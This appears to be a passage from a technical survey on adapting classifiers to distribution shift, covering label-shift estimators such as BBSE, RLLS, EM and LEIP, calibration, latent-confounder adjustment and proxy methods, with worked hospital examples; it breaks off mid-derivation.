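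Usually nobody knows q(y), and counting the classifier's positive predictions is a poor way to estimate it. Suppose the detector flags 80% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and 10% of healthy ones (its false positive rate). It then flags 17% of patients in the source, where only 10% are sick.

The detector's decision depends only on x, so under label shift both rates stay the same, and the prevalence follows as it did for hospital Q. If the detector flags 31% of target patients, the target prevalence q must satisfy

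0.31 = 0.80q + 0.10(1 − q),

which gives q = (0.31 − 0.10)/0.70 = 30%.

Black box shift estimation (BBSE), the method of Lipton and colleagues, does the same for any number of classes. It starts by training a classifier on half of the labelled source data. On the other half, it tabulates how often the classifier predicts class i when the truth is class j, a table known as the confusion matrix. Next it runs the classifier on the target inputs and records how often each prediction occurs. Finally it solves one linear equation per class:

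q(prediction i) = Σⱼ p(prediction i, class j) · w(j).

In the example, the two equations are 0.31 = 0.08w(sick) + 0.09w(healthy) and 0.69 = 0.02w(sick) + 0.81w(healthy). Solving them gives the same weights as before, 3 for sick and 0.78 for healthy. Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier with these weights. They learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

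The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, because the confusion matrix accounts for its errors, but the matrix must be invertible. For two classes, this means that the sensitivity must differ from the false positive rate. If a detector flags sick and healthy patients equally often, the share it flags doesn't depend on how many are sick. The estimated prevalence is (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate), so when the two rates are close, a small error in the share flagged causes a large error in the estimate. The table below shows the effect for 1,000 target patients, a true prevalence of 30% and a false positive rate known to be 10%.

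| Sensitivity | Share flagged | Standard error of estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 2.1 points |
| 50% | 22% | 3.3 points |
| 30% | 16% | 5.8 points |
| 20% | 13% | 10.6 points |
| 12% | 10.6% | 48.7 points |
| 10% | 10% | no estimate possible |

Lipton and colleagues proved a bound of the same form. Their bound on the squared error of the weights is inversely proportional to the number of examples, up to logarithmic factors, but grows as 1/σ², where σ is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. The smaller σ is, the closer the matrix is to being non-invertible.

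With more than two classes, the problem can be harder to spot. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) describes the target inputs as a mixture of the class distributions and requires those distributions to be linearly independent. If the records of mildly ill patients looked exactly like an even mixture of those of healthy and severely ill patients, no amount of unlabelled data could distinguish an increase in mild illness from an equal increase in the other two groups.

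Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. If the detector happens to flag only 8% of patients, the estimated prevalence is −3%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero and skip the correction when σ is too small.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues handle noise more gradually. Their method, regularized learning under label shift (RLLS), estimates the change in the weights, θ = w − 1, by minimizing

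‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖.

Here Ĉ is the estimated confusion matrix and b̂ is the change in the frequency of each prediction between source and target. The second term pulls the estimate towards no shift, with strength Δ, which reflects the uncertainty in Ĉ. The final weights are 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1. In the example, λ = 1/2 would give weights of 2 and 0.89, equivalent to a prevalence of 20%. A source probability of 0.50 would then become 0.69.

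"Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts" reports tests of weighting on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using 1,000 source images in which five of the ten digits were rare. Ignoring the weights worked best with only a few target images, partial weighting with 10 to 500, and full weighting with more than 1,000. With better classifiers, full weighting became worthwhile with fewer target images. RLLS estimated the weights more accurately than BBSE, especially for large shifts, but in some cases a classifier trained without weights beat both.

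### Expectation-maximization

A confusion matrix throws away the difference between a patient with a 51% chance of disease and one with a 99% chance. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed a method that uses the probabilities themselves. It is an instance of expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data, here the target labels, are missing:

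1. Start by guessing that the target has the source's class frequencies.
2. Correct each target patient's probabilities with the formula above, using the current guess.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target patients. This average is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Suppose the detector reports only the true source probabilities, 47% for flagged patients and 2.4% for the rest. The estimated prevalence starts at 10%, rises to 16.3%, 21.7%, 25.4%, 27.5% and 28.7% over the first five updates, and eventually settles at 30%. At that point a flagged patient has a 77% chance of disease and an unflagged one 8.7%, which again averages to 30% over all patients.

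Each round makes the observed target inputs more probable under the model, or at least no less. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a merely local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, showed that this can't happen. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of N target inputs is

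Σₖ log Σ_y [q(y)/p(y)] p(y|xₖ).

The log-likelihood is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of q(y), so it is concave and has no separate local peaks. EM is therefore only one way to find the maximum likelihood estimate, and any standard optimizer would also work.

Saerens and colleagues tested EM on three medical data sets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases from each class and tested them on data in which one class made up 20% of the cases.

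| Data set | Frequency estimated by EM (true value 20%) | Accuracy uncorrected | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The gains are large where the classifier was mediocre and small for breast cancer, where most cases were already clear. These tests can't show whether label shift is realistic, because the researchers created the shift by leaving out cases from one class. On artificial data with no shift, the correction lowered accuracy only slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9%.

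### Why calibration matters

EM treats the classifier's probabilities as correct, but modern neural networks are often overconfident. For example, suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common in the source, and a classifier is right 84% of the time in each class but always reports 95% confidence. If A makes up only 10% of the target, the classifier will predict A for 22.8% of cases, and most of those predictions will be wrong. Maximum likelihood recovers the true 10% if the confidence is correctly set to 84%. With the reported 95%, it assumes too few mistakes and estimates 19.8%.

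More target data won't remove the error caused by miscalibration. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, analysed a similar example with two bell curves and found that the error is proportional both to the miscalibration and to the size of the real shift. Their general bound has one term that shrinks as the target sample grows and another that depends on the calibration error. They also proved that maximum likelihood converges to the right answer if the classifier is calibrated on the source and its confusion matrix, computed from probabilities instead of hard predictions, is invertible. Calibrating each class separately isn't enough, because the calibration has to hold for the whole list of class probabilities at once.

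The usual remedy is to recalibrate on held-out source data. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number, which makes all its predictions more or less extreme. Alexandari and colleagues found that this still leaves some classes with average probabilities that are too high or too low, so they added a constant for each class and called the method bias-corrected temperature scaling.

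They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with randomly drawn class frequencies in the target set. In the most extreme setting, a few of the ten classes usually make up nearly all of the target set. These are the median squared errors of the estimated weights, in thousandths, with 8,000 validation and 8,000 target images. The BBSE and RLLS variants shown build the confusion matrix from the classifier's probabilities.

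| Calibration | EM | BBSE | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

Calibration moved EM from worst by a wide margin to best, but hardly affected the other two methods. It also increased EM's gain in accuracy. Among retinal images from people screened for diabetic eye disease, 73% were healthy in the source and 50% in the target. With 1,500 validation images, EM improved accuracy there by 2.2 percentage points without calibration and by 4.6 with bias-corrected calibration. However, RLLS was somewhat better than EM on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 when shifts were mild and samples were larger.

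Garg and colleagues attributed the advantage of maximum likelihood to its use of finer probabilities. The confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration, since it replaces the classifier's confidence score with the observed frequency of each class among cases with the same prediction. When they limited maximum likelihood to this information, it did about as well as BBSE. Similarly, in the disease example, EM with two reported values gave the same 30% as the linear equations. With finer probabilities, the squared error of maximum likelihood was 2 to 10 times lower than that of the confusion matrix methods, depending on the size of the shift.

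### The incremental prior update

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (April 2026), Zhang, Batista and Kanhere proposed a method called LEIP that corrects a classifier's predictions one case at a time. It first counts the predicted classes of the cases where the classifier is most confident, and uses these counts as a rough estimate of the target frequencies. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, correcting each one with the current estimate and adding its most likely class to the counts. At the end it corrects every case again with the final estimate and recounts the classes.

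On CIFAR-10, with bias-corrected temperature scaling and 2,500 validation images, LEIP had a lower average squared error than EM at all three levels of shift. In thousandths, the errors were 2.07 for LEIP and 3.16 for EM under extreme shifts, 0.57 and 1.23 under moderate ones, and 0.33 and 1.15 under mild ones. Without calibration, LEIP did worse than RLLS under extreme shifts, with an error of 12.6 compared with 5.3.

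LEIP relies on the classifier being accurate, as Zhang, Batista and Kanhere acknowledge. In the disease example, even a flagged patient has only a 47% chance of disease in the source, so the most likely class for every patient is "healthy" and LEIP's first count would contain no sick patients. Every correction would multiply the probability of disease by zero, and the final estimate would be 0% instead of 30%. The published tests used only CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where classes rarely overlap this much. EM is safer for a rare disease with ambiguous symptoms.

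The same paper casts doubt on how much a better estimate helps the classifier. Under extreme shifts, correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly but considerably lowered the average recall, the share of each class that the classifier finds. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers are not reliable. But the loss of recall isn't evidence against the formula, because when a class becomes rare, a rule that maximizes accuracy should predict it less often and will miss more of its members. A hospital that must not miss these cases should keep the corrected probabilities and lower the threshold for acting on them.

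### When the symptoms change too

The main objection to assuming label shift is that the members of a class often change along with its frequency. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) give the example of COVID-19 in *RLSbench*. As the share of positive tests rose and fell, treatment protocols, the ages of infected people and the virus also changed. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) adds that hospitals use different equipment, so the same disease can produce different measurements.

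Even a small change in the false positive rate can distort the estimated prevalence. Suppose the true prevalence is 30% and the false positive rate in the target setting is 12%, but the team still assumes 10%. The estimated prevalence is then 32% if the detector's sensitivity is 80%, and 44% if its sensitivity is 20%. A weak detector magnifies this error just as it magnifies sampling noise, and a larger sample reduces the noise without correcting the error.

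Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proved that RLLS degrades gradually when label shift is only approximately true. Their bound on the extra loss grows by 2(1 + λ)d, where d is the average of |1 − p(x|y)/q(x|y)| over the target. This result is reassuring in principle, but the bound is loose. If the flag were the only input, the small drift above would give d = 0.028, and with full weighting (λ = 1) the bound would grow by 0.11 on a loss that runs from 0 to 1.

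In practice, the correction may still help when the assumption is somewhat wrong. Garg and colleagues call this setting relaxed label shift, where the class frequencies can change freely but the distance between p(x|y) and q(x|y) stays below some small ε for every class. They studied it with RLSbench, a benchmark built from 14 data sets that include photographs, satellite images, tumour slides from different hospitals, online comments, and income data from different US states. These gave 56 pairs of source and target in which the inputs within each class differed for realistic reasons. They then resampled each target to change its class frequencies, at four levels of severity plus no change, with two random draws each. This produced 560 shifts, on which they trained more than 30,000 models.

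They compared 13 methods, most of which use unlabelled target data to adapt a neural network. Some train the network to represent source and target inputs similarly, which is risky when class frequencies differ. If 10% of source patients and 30% of target patients are sick, the two groups' representations can match only if some sick patients are represented like healthy ones. Other methods train the network on its own predictions for the target data. Under the most severe changes in class frequency, almost all the popular methods did worse than a classifier trained on the source alone. The exception was Noisy Student, which trains on its own predictions.

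Two corrections changed this. The first resamples the training data in every pass so that each class is equally common, using predicted labels for the target data. The second estimates the target's class frequencies with methods such as RLLS or maximum likelihood, then applies the formula from the start of this section. Together they often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class frequencies changed a lot, and changed it by less than half a point otherwise. No method was best in every case, but for text, an ordinary classifier trained on the source data, with its probabilities corrected, worked best overall.

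These results are good evidence that label shift corrections can be useful even when p(x|y) changes, but the evidence has three limitations. The benchmark changed the class frequencies by random resampling, independently of the changes within each class, whereas in an epidemic a new variant of a virus may both raise the number of cases and alter the symptoms. It scored accuracy and estimated class frequencies, but did not test whether the corrected probabilities were right. The results also depended on when training stopped. A developer without target labels must choose that point by accuracy on the source. Doing so instead of using accuracy on the target made a difference of about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data, comparable to the gains from the corrections.

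Researchers also have no agreed way to tell whether a shift is small enough to count as relaxed label shift. Garg and colleagues note that ε is hard to check with finite samples. They describe the differences between CIFAR-10 and a later re-collection of it as benign compared with other image shifts in their benchmark. But *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* reports, from visual inspection, that the differences between CIFAR-10 and such a re-collection might be too large, and uses altered test images to simulate milder ones.

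Another response is to change the assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets the class frequencies change differently for different values of some recorded features z, and requires only that the remaining inputs have the same distribution given both y and z. If z is age, this assumption can hold in an epidemic that spreads mainly among the young, provided that sick people of each age have the same symptoms as before. The ordinary label shift assumption would fail here if young patients had milder symptoms than old ones, because the average patient's symptoms would change.

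This only works if someone has recorded the relevant feature. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out that symptoms may depend on a patient's city and living conditions, which many data sets leave out. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder breaks the assumption, but add that label shift could still be a good approximation.

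## The view that a hidden common cause changes both

Populations seldom differ in only one respect. A third view, alongside covariate shift and label shift, is that these differences come from one hidden cause. For example, if patients at hospital Q are poorer than those at hospital P, their records, their rate of disease and the link between the two may all differ.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) make a strong case for this view in *When Shift Happens*. They argue that privacy constraints, measurement errors or limits on data collection often leave relevant variables unrecorded, and that many of these variables influence both the inputs and the label. When the distribution of such a variable changes, p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) can all change at once.

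### The joint ratio under latent shift

Call the people who share a value of the hidden confounder U a group. Under latent shift, the sizes of the groups change but q(x,y|u) = p(x,y|u). Summing over the groups gives

q(x,y) = Σᵤ q(u) p(x,y|u)

= Σᵤ [q(u)/p(u)] p(x,y,u)

= p(x,y) Σᵤ p(u|x,y) q(u)/p(u).

Dividing by p(x,y) gives the joint ratio:

r(x,y) = Σᵤ p(u|x,y) · q(u)/p(u).

Each group has a growth factor, q(u)/p(u). The ratio r(x, y) for an input-label pair is the average of these factors, weighted by the probability that a source case with that input and label belongs to each group. That probability generally depends on both x and y, so r does too.

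The derivation divides by p(u), so overlap now has to hold for the groups, meaning that every group in the target must also occur in the source. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024) state this assumption explicitly in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*.

### The adjustment formula

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use the same assumption to find q(y|x). Start by averaging over the groups:

q(y|x) = Σᵤ q(y|x,u) q(u|x) = Σᵤ p(y|x,u) q(u|x).

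The second step holds because nothing changes within a group. For the same reason, Bayes' rule makes q(u|x) proportional to p(u|x) q(u)/p(u). Substituting this gives the adjustment formula,

q(y|x) ∝ Σᵤ p(y|x,u) p(u|x) q(u)/p(u),

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label". Making the probabilities of all the labels add up to 1 fixes that factor.

We first calculate how likely this patient is to belong to each group at Q, then average the groups' risks, weighted by those probabilities. The first step is the label shift correction with u in place of y, so the growth factors can come from the confusion matrix method of Lipton and colleagues, applied to a classifier that predicts the group instead of the disease.

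The team can use the formula directly if the source data include U and the target data do not. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that this can happen with sensitive demographic categories, which a developer may collect for training but not have when the model is in use. The team also does not need a new model for each hospital, since it only has to re-estimate the growth factors.

### A worked example

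Suppose the hidden variable is whether a patient has a regular doctor, and the only item in the record is whether the patient visited an emergency department in the past year. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Regular doctor (U = 0) | No regular doctor (U = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients at P | 90% | 10% |
| Share of patients at Q | 10% | 90% |
| Had an emergency visit (X = 1) | 20% | 60% |
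| Chance of disease without a visit | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of disease with a visit | 70% | 30% |

People with a regular doctor go to the emergency department mainly when something is seriously wrong. People without one also go with minor complaints, and those who never go may have had no care. A visit is therefore a bad sign for people with a regular doctor but a mildly good one for people without.

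| Patients per 1,000 | Hospital P | Hospital Q | Ratio r(x,y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit, sick | 144 | 176 | 1.22 |
| Visit, healthy | 96 | 384 | 4.00 |
| No visit, sick | 92 | 188 | 2.04 |
| No visit, healthy | 668 | 252 | 0.38 |

For example, 42 of the 96 healthy patients with a visit at P have no regular doctor. The growth factors are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for patients without a regular doctor and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 for patients with one, so r = (42/96) × 9 + (54/96) × 1/9 = 4. The four ratios do not fit Tasche's factorizable joint shift either, which requires r to be a product h(x)g(y). Dividing the ratio with a visit by the ratio without one would then give the same number for the sick and the healthy, but it gives 0.6 for the sick and 10.6 for the healthy.

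A model trained at P predicts a 60% chance of disease after a visit and 12% otherwise. At Q the true figures are 31% and 43%, so the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Its accuracy falls from 81% to 43%, while a model that called everyone healthy would score 64%. Its AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.44, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

| Method | Chance of disease, no visit | Chance of disease, visit | Accuracy at Q |
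|---|---|---|---|
| Truth at Q | 0.43 | 0.31 | 64% |
| Source model | 0.12 | 0.60 | 43% |
| Input weighting | 0.12 | 0.60 | 43% |
| Label shift correction, BBSE estimate | 0.79 | 0.98 | 36% |
| Label shift correction, true prevalence | 0.20 | 0.74 | 43% |
| Adjustment for U | 0.43 | 0.31 | 64% |

Weighting by inputs gives every patient with a visit a weight of 2.33 and every other patient a weight of 0.58. Among patients with a visit, the sick and the healthy get the same weight, so the weighted share who are sick is still 60%. The model already fits a separate probability for each of the two inputs, so the weights don't change it. But they mislead anyone who uses them for evaluation, because importance-weighted validation at P predicts 72% accuracy at Q.

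BBSE does more damage. At P the model flags 61% of the sick and 12.6% of the healthy. At Q it flags 56% of all patients, so BBSE estimates the prevalence as

(0.56 − 0.126) / (0.610 − 0.126) = 90%.

The true prevalence is 36%. The number of flags rose mainly because the false positive rate went from 13% to 60%, and BBSE assumes this rate does not change. Expectation-maximization gives the same 90% here because the model outputs only two different probabilities.

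The label-shift correction fails even if the team knows the true prevalence. It multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so a visit still looks worse than no visit.

Adjusting for U works if P has recorded who has a regular doctor. At Q, 56% of patients have a visit. If q is the share of Q's patients without a regular doctor, then 0.56 = 0.6q + 0.2(1 − q), so q is 90%. This group's share of all patients is 9 times as large at Q as at P, and the other group's share is 1/9 as large. At P, 25% of the patients with a visit have no regular doctor. Scaling both groups gives 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 for those without a regular doctor and 0.75 × 1/9 = 0.083 for those with one, so 96% of Q's patients with a visit have no regular doctor. The average risk for patients with a visit at Q is therefore 0.96 × 0.3 + 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.31, which is correct. The same steps give 0.43 for patients without a visit.

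Both corrected risks are below 50%, so the adjusted model classifies everyone as healthy and is only 64% accurate. No model with this one input can be more accurate at Q. The correction is still useful to a doctor who would order a test for anyone with a risk above 40%.

It also relies on little data. With 1,000 patients at P, only 40 have neither a regular doctor nor a visit, so the estimate of their 50% risk has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. At Q, that group makes up 360 of the 440 patients without a visit.

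Smaller shifts do less harm, though the prevalence estimate goes wrong well before the decisions do:

| Share with no regular doctor at Q | True prevalence | BBSE estimate | Source model's accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (as at P) | 23.6% | 23.6% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 26.0% | 36.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 50% | 30.0% | 56.6% | 62.0% | 70.0% |
| 90% | 36.4% | 89.6% | 42.8% | 63.6% |

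### When the standard corrections do no harm

With two groups, the error from assuming covariate shift is a simple product:

q(y|x) − p(y|x) = [q(U=1|x) − p(U=1|x)] · [p(y|x,U=1) − p(y|x,U=0)].

The first bracket is the change in the group's share among people with input x. The second is the difference in risk between the groups. For patients with a visit, these are 0.71 and −0.40, and their product is the drop from 60% to 31%.

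The error is zero at every input only if one of the brackets is always zero. The first bracket is zero if X reveals U, because patients with the same record then belong to the same group at both P and Q. The second is zero if Y is independent of U given X, meaning that once the record is known, a patient's group doesn't help predict the disease. This includes the case where X determines Y.

The product also limits the error a hidden confounder can cause. If the two groups' risks never differ by more than 3 points for the same record, the source model's probabilities are off by at most 3 points, however much the population changes. A defender of covariate shift can therefore accept that hidden confounders are everywhere and still say that a rich enough record makes most of them unimportant.

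The corresponding formula for label shift swaps x and y:

q(x|y) − p(x|y) = [q(U=1|y) − p(U=1|y)] · [p(x|y,U=1) − p(x|y,U=0)].

If U is independent of X given Y, label shift holds and its correction is right. With two groups, p(x|y) stays the same only under this condition. The correction can also be harmless by chance, for example when covariate shift holds and the class frequencies don't change, because the true class weights then all equal 1.

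In their preprint of December 2022, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues went further and claimed, too strongly, that both errors are zero only if there is no shift. They argued that each error, which is a sum over the groups, cannot be zero because its terms are not zero. But positive and negative terms can cancel, and in the covariate shift error they cancel completely when U affects Y only through X. In their experiments section, they also say that the source model remains the best predictor if X reveals U or Y.

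Their formal assumptions do exclude the simplest exceptions, since they require every arrow in the causal graph to produce a statistical dependence in the data. This is enough to make the claim about covariate shift hold for two groups, but with three or more, the terms can still cancel and the claim can fail. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues published the paper in 2023, they kept the error formulas but dropped the claim.

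### The 2022 simulation

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tested the corrections on artificial data. Each data set had 10,000 cases, 70% of them for training. The group U = 1 made up 10% of the source and between 10% and 90% of each target. The input was a pair of continuous measurements, centred on (−1, 1) in one group and (1, −1) in the other. The input affected the label through three yes-or-no variables, and its effects on them had opposite signs in the two groups.

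The results below are for the largest shift, averaged over ten training runs. "Label weighting" used the target's true class frequencies, while BBSE had to estimate them. The paper's method estimated the hidden groups from extra variables in the source data.

| Method | AUROC in source | AUROC in target | Accuracy in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.956 | 0.686 | 79.7% |
| Input weighting | 0.911 | 0.327 | 92.0% |
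| Label weighting | 0.956 | 0.685 | 82.9% |
| BBSE | 0.955 | 0.679 | 58.8% |
| Authors' method | 0.943 | 0.813 | 89.2% |
| Adjustment with U known in source | 0.784 | 0.917 | 93.2% |
| Model trained on target labels | 0.761 | 0.919 | 93.4% |

When U was known, the formula did almost as well as a model trained on target labels. The paper's method recovered a little over half of the lost AUROC. In a simpler version that sorted the inputs into two clusters, the typical error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.194 for the source model to 0.056 after adjustment.

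The two label shift methods hardly changed the AUROC, as the worked example would suggest.

The methods rank differently on accuracy. Input weighting has the worst AUROC in the table but better accuracy than the proposed method, probably because the classes are very unequal. The formulas that generated the data imply that more than 90% of target cases are positive, so a model that called every case positive would have beaten the source model, BBSE and the proposed method on accuracy. AUROC is more informative here because it shows whether a model can pick out the few negative cases.

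The simulation shows that the standard corrections can fail badly, but not how often they do. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and they chose the parameters so that the source model would fail "in a predictable way". They made the relation between input and label differ enough between groups to change the ranking of cases, and they made sure that X revealed neither U nor Y.

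Tsai and colleagues repeated the task with different models and again found that input and label weighting got worse as the shift grew, while their own method stayed nearly constant. This is a useful check on the implementation, but it isn't independent evidence about the world, because the data came from the same formulas and all eight researchers had worked on the first paper. Artificial data also cannot show how often real shifts look like this.

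### Why input weighting did harm

Input weighting changed nothing in the two-valued example, but in the simulation it lowered the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.327. This is because a network with continuous inputs has no separate probability for each input. Fitting some cases better can mean fitting others worse, and the weights change which cases it fits better. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) points out that even flexible models may be unable to represent the true relation.

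A small invented case shows how the new compromise can be worse. The input is now 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in group 0 and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in group 1. The risks at these inputs are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 in group 0, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in group 1. As before, group 1's share grows from 10% to 90%.

| Input | Share of source | Share of target | Risk in source | Risk in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
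| 0 | 55% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 66% | 34% |
| 2 | 15% | 55% | 26% | 49% |

A straight line fitted to the source data without weights slopes upwards, because the large rise in risk from 0 to 1 dominates the fit. It ranks the target cases in the right order, with an AUROC of 0.64. Weighting by inputs gives more influence to the step from 1 to 2, where the risk falls in the source. The weighted line therefore slopes slightly downwards, and its AUROC in the target is 0.36.

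At input 2, 60% of the source cases belong to group 0, compared with 2% of the target cases. Input weighting multiplies the weight of each of these source cases by 3.67, regardless of group. It therefore gives more weight to people who look like target patients but mostly belong to group 0, which is rare among those patients. Weighting each case by its group's growth factor, q(u)/p(u), would be correct and would restore the upward slope.

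Something similar probably happened in the simulation, though Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did not test for it. Noise from large or badly estimated weights may also have contributed. The AUROC of the input-weighted model had a standard deviation of 0.135 across training runs, compared with 0.001 for the source model.

### How much the assumption rules out

Without further restrictions, the definition of latent shift rules out almost nothing. It allows U to be the pair (X, Y) itself. Everything conditional on U is then trivially the same in both settings, so any shift with overlap counts as a latent shift, including version C of hospital Q, where the meaning of the test reversed.

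The limits placed on U determine what the assumption rules out. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) describes Alabdulmohsin and colleagues as attributing the entire shift to a discrete confounder. For discrete data, they also require that U have no more values than the inputs do. If a team assumes that U has two values when it has five, its answer may be wrong even though the formula is correct.

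Limiting the number of groups still does not make the answer unique. If nobody has recorded which patients have a regular doctor, the rise in visits from 24% to 56% of patients fits the covariate shift answer, BBSE's answer and the truth equally well. As Reddy and colleagues observe, the relation that stays stable under a latent shift is conditional on U, so it doesn't appear in data that omit U.

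Having U in the source data is enough only if the inputs carry some information about it. If 40% of each group had an emergency visit, 40% of patients at Q would have had one whatever the mix of groups. No one could then tell from the unlabelled records that the mix had changed, even though the risk after a visit had changed from 66% to 34%. If the inputs identify the group perfectly, the adjustment is unnecessary.

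When nobody has recorded U even in the source, the team needs a proxy, such as a patient's home region as a rough indicator of income. Recovering enough about U from proxies requires further assumptions, and researchers are still trying to weaken those assumptions. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026), for example, deals with proxies that are too crude to recover the individual values of U.

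## Correcting for a hidden cause with proxies and several sources

A confounder such as gender may be recorded in the training data but unknown when the classifier is used. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, imagine a program that uses people's tweets to predict whether they smoke. Because of how the data was collected, 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the training set smoke. The program learns to treat words that women use more often as signs of smoking. If it is then used on a population where only 10% of the women smoke, those words lead to wrong predictions.

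Their correction needs no data from the target. It trains a model on the text x and the confounder u together. For a new person, whose u is unknown, it averages over the possible values:

prediction = Σᵤ p(y|x,u) p(u).

An ordinary classifier in effect uses p(u|x) here instead of p(u). It infers from the text that someone is probably a woman, and from this that she probably smokes. Using p(u) blocks that inference.

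Suppose that half the people are women, and that 80% of women and 20% of men use a certain word, whether or not they smoke. The ordinary classifier gives people who use the word an 82% chance of smoking and everyone else 58%. In the new population the true figures are 18% and 42%, so the classifier ranks people in the wrong order. The adjusted model gives everyone 70%, because the word provides no information about smoking once gender is known. That is better than a reversed ranking, but only 30% of the new population smokes, so 70% is still far too high.

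This is a latent shift if the groups are the four combinations of gender and smoking, and people in each combination write as before. It is not one if the groups are just men and women, because the smoking rate within each group changes. With unlabelled target texts, a team could estimate how much each combination's share had changed and use the adjustment formula from the previous section, which would also correct the probabilities.

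Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), tested the method on three tasks. In one data set, the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression fell from 85% to 60% as the confounder's relation to the label changed, and in one setting the adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. The clearest case was predicting whether each of 6,000 Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. The researchers selected users to vary the share of New Yorkers among the men from 10% to 90%, independently in the training and test sets. The adjusted model was about 20 points more accurate than the ordinary one under large shifts and about 2 points less accurate when there was no shift.

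These gains depended on multiplying the model's two extra inputs for gender by 10. Logistic regression penalizes large coefficients, so the model incurs a smaller penalty for using the scaled-up inputs than for using gendered words, and the coefficients of those words shrink towards zero. Without the scaling, accuracy under large shifts was about 15 points lower.

In confounding by provenance, the confounder is where the data came from. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the same formula to clinical notes from two institutions. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) uses a separate classifier to predict the confounder when the training data lack it. That classifier still has to be trained on other data in which the confounder is recorded.

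### When nobody has recorded the confounder

The remaining methods don't need any recorded values of U. Most rely on a proxy W, such as a patient's home region when U is income. Some also need a concept C, a summary that stands between the input and the label. If the input is a raw record of temperatures and blood cultures, C might be a doctor's note on whether an infection is present and how far it has spread.

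The methods differ in the data they need. All of them assume a latent shift and require every group in the target to occur in the source.

| Method | Source data | Target data |
|---|---|---|
| Eigendecomposition | Inputs, labels, proxy, concept | Inputs |
| Bridge function with concepts | Inputs, labels, proxy, concept | Inputs, proxy, concept |
| Bridge function with several sources | Inputs, labels and proxy from each environment | Inputs, proxy |
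| Mixture of experts with a proxy | Inputs, labels, proxy | Inputs |
| Mixture of experts with several sources | Inputs from each environment, labels from at least one | Inputs |

### Recovering the groups

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed that a proxy and a concept together can reveal the hidden groups. The invented table below covers 1,000 patients at hospital P whose doctors all wrote the same note, so C is fixed. X records whether the patient visited an emergency department, and W records whether the patient lives in a certain region.

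| | Patients | Of whom sick |
|---|---|---|
| Visit, lives in the region | 190 | 62 |
| Visit, lives elsewhere | 210 | 108 |
| No visit, lives in the region | 160 | 68 |
| No visit, lives elsewhere | 440 | 312 |

Arrange these numbers in two matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1, p(w); p(x), p(x,w)] = [1, 0.35; 0.40, 0.19]

B = [p(y), p(y,w); p(y,x), p(y,x,w)] = [0.55, 0.13; 0.17, 0.062]

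Here x means a visit, w means living in the region and y means being sick. The method assumes that within a hidden group, and for a given note, these three facts are independent of each other. Each entry of A is then a sum with one term per group, and the matching entry of B has the same terms, each multiplied by that group's risk of disease. In matrix form, A = FG and B = FΛG. The matrix G has a row (1, p(w|u)) for each group, Λ has the groups' risks on its diagonal, and F contains everything else. F cancels in the product

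A⁻¹B = G⁻¹ΛG = [0.90, 0.06; −1.00, 0.20].

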